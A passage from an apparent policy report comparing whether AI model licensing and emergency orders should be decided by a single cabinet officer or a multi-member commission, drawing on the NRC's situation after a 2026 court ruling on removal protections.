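It is too early to see the effect at the NRC. The commission was back to five members at the start of 2026 (Morgan Lewis, 2026). *'Independence does not mean isolation'* (Acharya, 2026) reports that its chairman, Ho Nieh, has defended its autonomy while arguing that rising demand for power requires regulators to license reactors more quickly. The Energy Innovation Reform Project supports reform of the agency but warned in July that the changes must not damage public confidence in the agency's independent judgment. Commissioners who now vote for a fast approval may be sincere, but outsiders have less reason to assume so than they did in 2012.

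### An officer or a board for AI

Most of the AI bills give the final decision to one officer, either the Secretary of Commerce or the secretary of a new department. The MONITOR Act's sponsor has not said who would lead its new regulator. The plan modeled on FINRA, the brokerage industry's self-regulator, comes closest to a board because FINRA has one.

*Slaughter* does not affect designs that give licensing to a cabinet secretary, because the president could already remove a secretary at will. It does weaken the case for a commission, since Congress probably can no longer create one whose members are hard to fire, as it could before June 2026. A commission would still provide several members' judgments, a public vote and written dissents, which a single secretary does not.

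A single officer can act faster than a commission and is easier to blame. Lutnick banned Fable within a day of Amazon's warning, and everyone knew he had signed the letter. Five commissioners would have taken longer, though perhaps only by hours, and one might have asked in writing whether other public models could do the same thing. For an emergency order that soon expires, speed matters more than a second opinion. A commission makes more sense for licenses and for renewing an emergency order after its first few weeks.

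A developer has the money and lawyers to fight a wrongful refusal, and under the July FRONTIER Act it could appeal an emergency order. Nobody has an equivalent right to contest a wrongful approval, and the people it will harm do not yet know who they are. A commissioner, adviser or tester who records an objection may be the only person to argue their side before the release.
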